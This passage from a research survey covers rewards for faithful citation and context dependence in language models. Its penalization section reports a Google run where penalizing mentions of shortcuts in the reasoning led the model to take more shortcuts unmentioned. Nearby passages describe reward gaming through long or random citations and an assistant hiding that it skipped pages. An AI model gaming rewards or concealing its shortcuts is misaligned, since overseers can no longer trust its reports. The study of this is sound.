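The answers stayed about as correct as before, scoring 69.8 compared with 69.6. Both halves of the reward helped. On one of the five datasets, choosing citations by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by the hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8. The comparison with ContextCite is less even because ContextCite had to find citations from scratch for a model without LongCite's training.

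The main gap in the evidence is that the researchers rewarded the model for citing sentences its answers depended on, but tested only whether the cited sentences supported the answers. GPT-4o judged citation correctness, and nobody altered the cited sentences afterwards to see whether the answers changed. The trained model's citations are probably more faithful too, since the reward measures faithfulness, but the 79.1 result doesn't show it.

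The differences between candidate citations' scores can also be small. One statement summarized three sentences of a government report on privacy. The citation with all three scored 0.578, while one that omitted a needed sentence and included an irrelevant one scored 0.547.

Later work has kept parts of this idea. *REFACT* (2026) rewards a model for citing enough content to answer the question, which resembles the sufficiency half of the idea, and finds this an important training signal. Its separate reward for matching the source had mixed effects. *CTRL-RAG* uses a reward based on contrasting likelihoods in reinforcement learning, which Chuang and colleagues had left for others to do.

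### When the model already knew the fact

For the sentence about oxygen, every page would earn a reward near zero, so tiny accidental differences could decide which page the model learns to cite. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when the context overlaps with the model's own knowledge, with all the methods it tested performing near chance at distinguishing between the two. SelfCite's reward has the same weakness because it depends on a statement becoming less likely when text is missing.

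A low reward doesn't prove that the model ignored the page, either. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect where an answer came from. When either memory or context would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Abbas and colleagues' tests with altered dates suggested the same thing. So a model often seems to take a fact from the page even when it could have recalled it from memory, and a reward based on removing the page would give almost no credit for citing that fact. Comparing the true page with an altered one should work better, though someone would have to write a plausible false version of each fact.

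A second copy of a fact distorts this removal test, as it does the others. If a news article also reports the tablet trial, the statement might still have a probability of 0.19 without page 19, and the reward for citing that page would fall from 4.83 to log(0.25/0.19), or 0.27.

For search agents, a single subtraction also misses documents that matter because they lead to other documents. For example, a page that names the right person may contain no part of the answer, but the agent may never find the answer without it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document at a time from an agent's search results, replayed the rest of the search, and recorded whether the answer got worse, whether the next query found less of the needed evidence, and whether the agent took more turns. Across 23,322 observations from 1,000 questions, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.026 with a standard score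 for how useful a document is by itself.

### Dependence on personal facts

Applying the same subtraction to a user's profile takes more care, because the mention is usually part of the sentence. Suppose an assistant opens with "Since you're a vegetarian" with probability 0.3 when the diet is in the profile and 0.0001 when it isn't, and then suggests chickpea curry with probability 0.1 either way. The opening would add log(3,000), or 8.0, to the reward and the curry would add nothing, so the mention has to be deleted first, as with *D*.

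Dependence can also be unwelcome, as in the advice to postpone the router reset until after a long run. *Less Is Personal* avoids this problem by using a reference output for each request. It scores a selection of records from a user's history by how much the selection raises the likelihood of that output compared with an empty profile. It adds a bonus if the user's own records help more than matched records from other people, and subtracts a penalty for length.

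The bonus applies only if the whole selection beats having no profile. Otherwise a harmful selection could earn it because the other users' records were even worse. The reward applies to the choice of records, not to the reply. Like the relevance selector that Zhang, Liu and August trained, it can give an assistant better facts, but the assistant may still mention them without using them.

### A chain of evidence for search agents

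In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead check an agent's citations against its log. Suppose a question asks for a marathon winner who later coached an Olympic champion and was born in a town with a famous bridge. An agent might find the champion's coach, guess that he is the answer and never check the town. If he is the right person, ordinary training with verifiable rewards gives the agent the full reward.

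Their citation-aware rubric reward divides the question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. A judge then makes three checks on each fact:

1. The final response names everyone and everything the fact involves.
2. The cited pages support the fact. The judge reads what the agent retrieved from those pages, so an invented address provides no support.
3. The fact connects to the answer through other supported facts.

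The last check stops the agent from naming just any town with a famous bridge. Such an answer would be true and easy to cite, but it would have nothing to do with the coach.

The share of facts that pass is *s*, and *o* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training method, C-GRPO, combines them as

reward = 0.7*o* + 0.3*o* × *s* / (the highest *s* among the attempts at the same question)

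If the best-supported attempt passes eight of ten facts, a correct answer that passes four gets a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer gets nothing, however well the agent supports it. When the researchers also gave wrong answers credit for their evidence, a 4-billion-parameter agent's score on the BrowseComp search test fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.7% it reached with no rubric.

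With room for long searches, C-GRPO beat training on correct answers alone by an average of 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter agent and 6.0 for a 30-billion one, across four tests. The researchers also counted how many facts the larger agent had established in a subset of BrowseComp questions, which contained 10.1 facts on average:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the answer only | Citation-aware reward |
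|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts with every name identified | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Also supported by the cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Also connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only the answer made the agents' evidence worse. Khan and Bhuyan had found no clear change in citations from such training, but they supplied the passages, while these agents decided when to stop searching. The gain from the new reward is less surprising because the researchers measured it with the rubric they had trained on, so the accuracy gains are better evidence that the reward helped.

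This reward uses a record of what the agent retrieved, which most of the judges in earlier sections lacked. It still measures support, so post-rationalized citations can receive the full reward, though a user may be happy with an answer the agent has gone back and checked. The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so attaching a citation to the wrong sentence doesn't lower the reward. Because the formula divides by the best attempt's score, an attempt with support for only two of ten facts receives the full reward if no other attempt does better.

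A correct answer with no support still gets 0.7. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical system, gives credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning is faithful to the evidence. Its fabrication rate was 4.7%, compared with 12.8% without that condition and 28.5% without any reward for faithfulness. Accuracy was about 75% in all three versions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

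### Why penalizing the mention is no cure

Taking points away for mentions works on its own only if the judge can tell whether the model used its context. The judge in the earlier worked example gives bare claims too much credit, but it can recognize the trial result. If it takes 0.5 points off for any claim, the honest attempt still scores 0.50, while the bare claim falls to 0.10 and the attempt with a claim to 0.25. But if a judge can't tell advice adapted to a marathon runner from generic advice, both get the same score once the mention is gone, and the model isn't rewarded for adapting its advice.

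A penalty can also remove true statements without changing the behavior they describe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

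Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the 61% as a fall in the frequency of hacking-related terms. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. If that means 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the acknowledged ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model seems to have talked about shortcuts much less without giving up many of the ones it acknowledged. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the terms stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. But this was a small run and not part of any production model.

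The case applies only partly here. Google's model was losing accurate admissions of what it had done, whereas a phrase like "since you're training for a marathon" often falsely implies that the assistant used that detail. Removing the phrase when it is empty hides no misconduct and leaves the runner slightly better off. The penalty also applied to the model's reasoning, which developers use for monitoring and users often never see.

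It applies best to context that does affect the answer. If raters dislike "as you suggested" and developers penalize it, the assistant can stop writing the phrase but keep adopting the user's guesses, so its answer looks to her like a second opinion. Similarly, a penalty on "I only read the summary" could teach an assistant that used to admit skipping 29 pages to skip them without saying so.

### What the stronger rewards cost

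SelfCite needs modest extra computation during training. Of the ten candidates generated per statement, about five remain after duplicates are removed, and each needs two probability calculations, one of them over nearly the whole document. After preference training, the model cites in the ordinary way with no extra computation, while ContextCite needs more for every reply. Replaying searches takes far more computation. *Bridge Evidence* needed about 23 replays per question, so a developer who made eight attempts at each question, as Zhang, Lv and colleagues did, would need nearly 190. There is little reason to use this much computation where a program can count words or a developer can check a log for the files the agent opened.

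Training for better citations can also slightly lower answer quality. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite individual cells. Without the faithfulness reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers improved slightly (F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.635), but its faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. It still cited real cells in perfect format, but essentially at random. Most users would accept slightly worse answers in exchange for faithful citations, but a developer who tracked only answers and format would choose the model with random citations.

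SelfCite's reward can be gamed with long citations, because citing more sentences usually makes the statement more likely given *E* and less likely without it. If the tablet sentence has a probability of 0.001 with no context, citing the entire report scores log(0.20/0.001), or 5.30, which is higher than the 4.83 for page 19. SelfCite therefore excluded citations of more than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence. It also balanced the lengths in its training pairs by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations. Without this balancing, average citation length rose from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens and F1 on one dataset fell from 64.1 to 60.5, whereas with it F1 rose to 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lengthened citations again, to 195 tokens, and eliminated almost all of the gain.

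Other systems have needed similar fixes. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to cite regions of page images. When the researchers removed the reward for final citations, the model marked overly large regions. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 cited addresses per response, and without their connection check, agents collected true but unrelated facts. A reward for dependence on the context that also shaped the wording of replies would probably encourage copying, because a model is very likely to produce a sentence word for word from page 19 when it has that page and very unlikely to when it doesn't.

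Users would most notice the loss of mentions that help them check an answer. A strict minimum score would remove the page number from the sentence about oxygen because the model could have written the sentence without that page, even though the runner might need it to check the claim. One solution is to label the two kinds of reference differently, with "based on p. 19" for a page that changed the answer and "see also p. 4" for one that only agrees with it. The reward for dependence would then apply to the first label, and an ordinary support checker could check the second.
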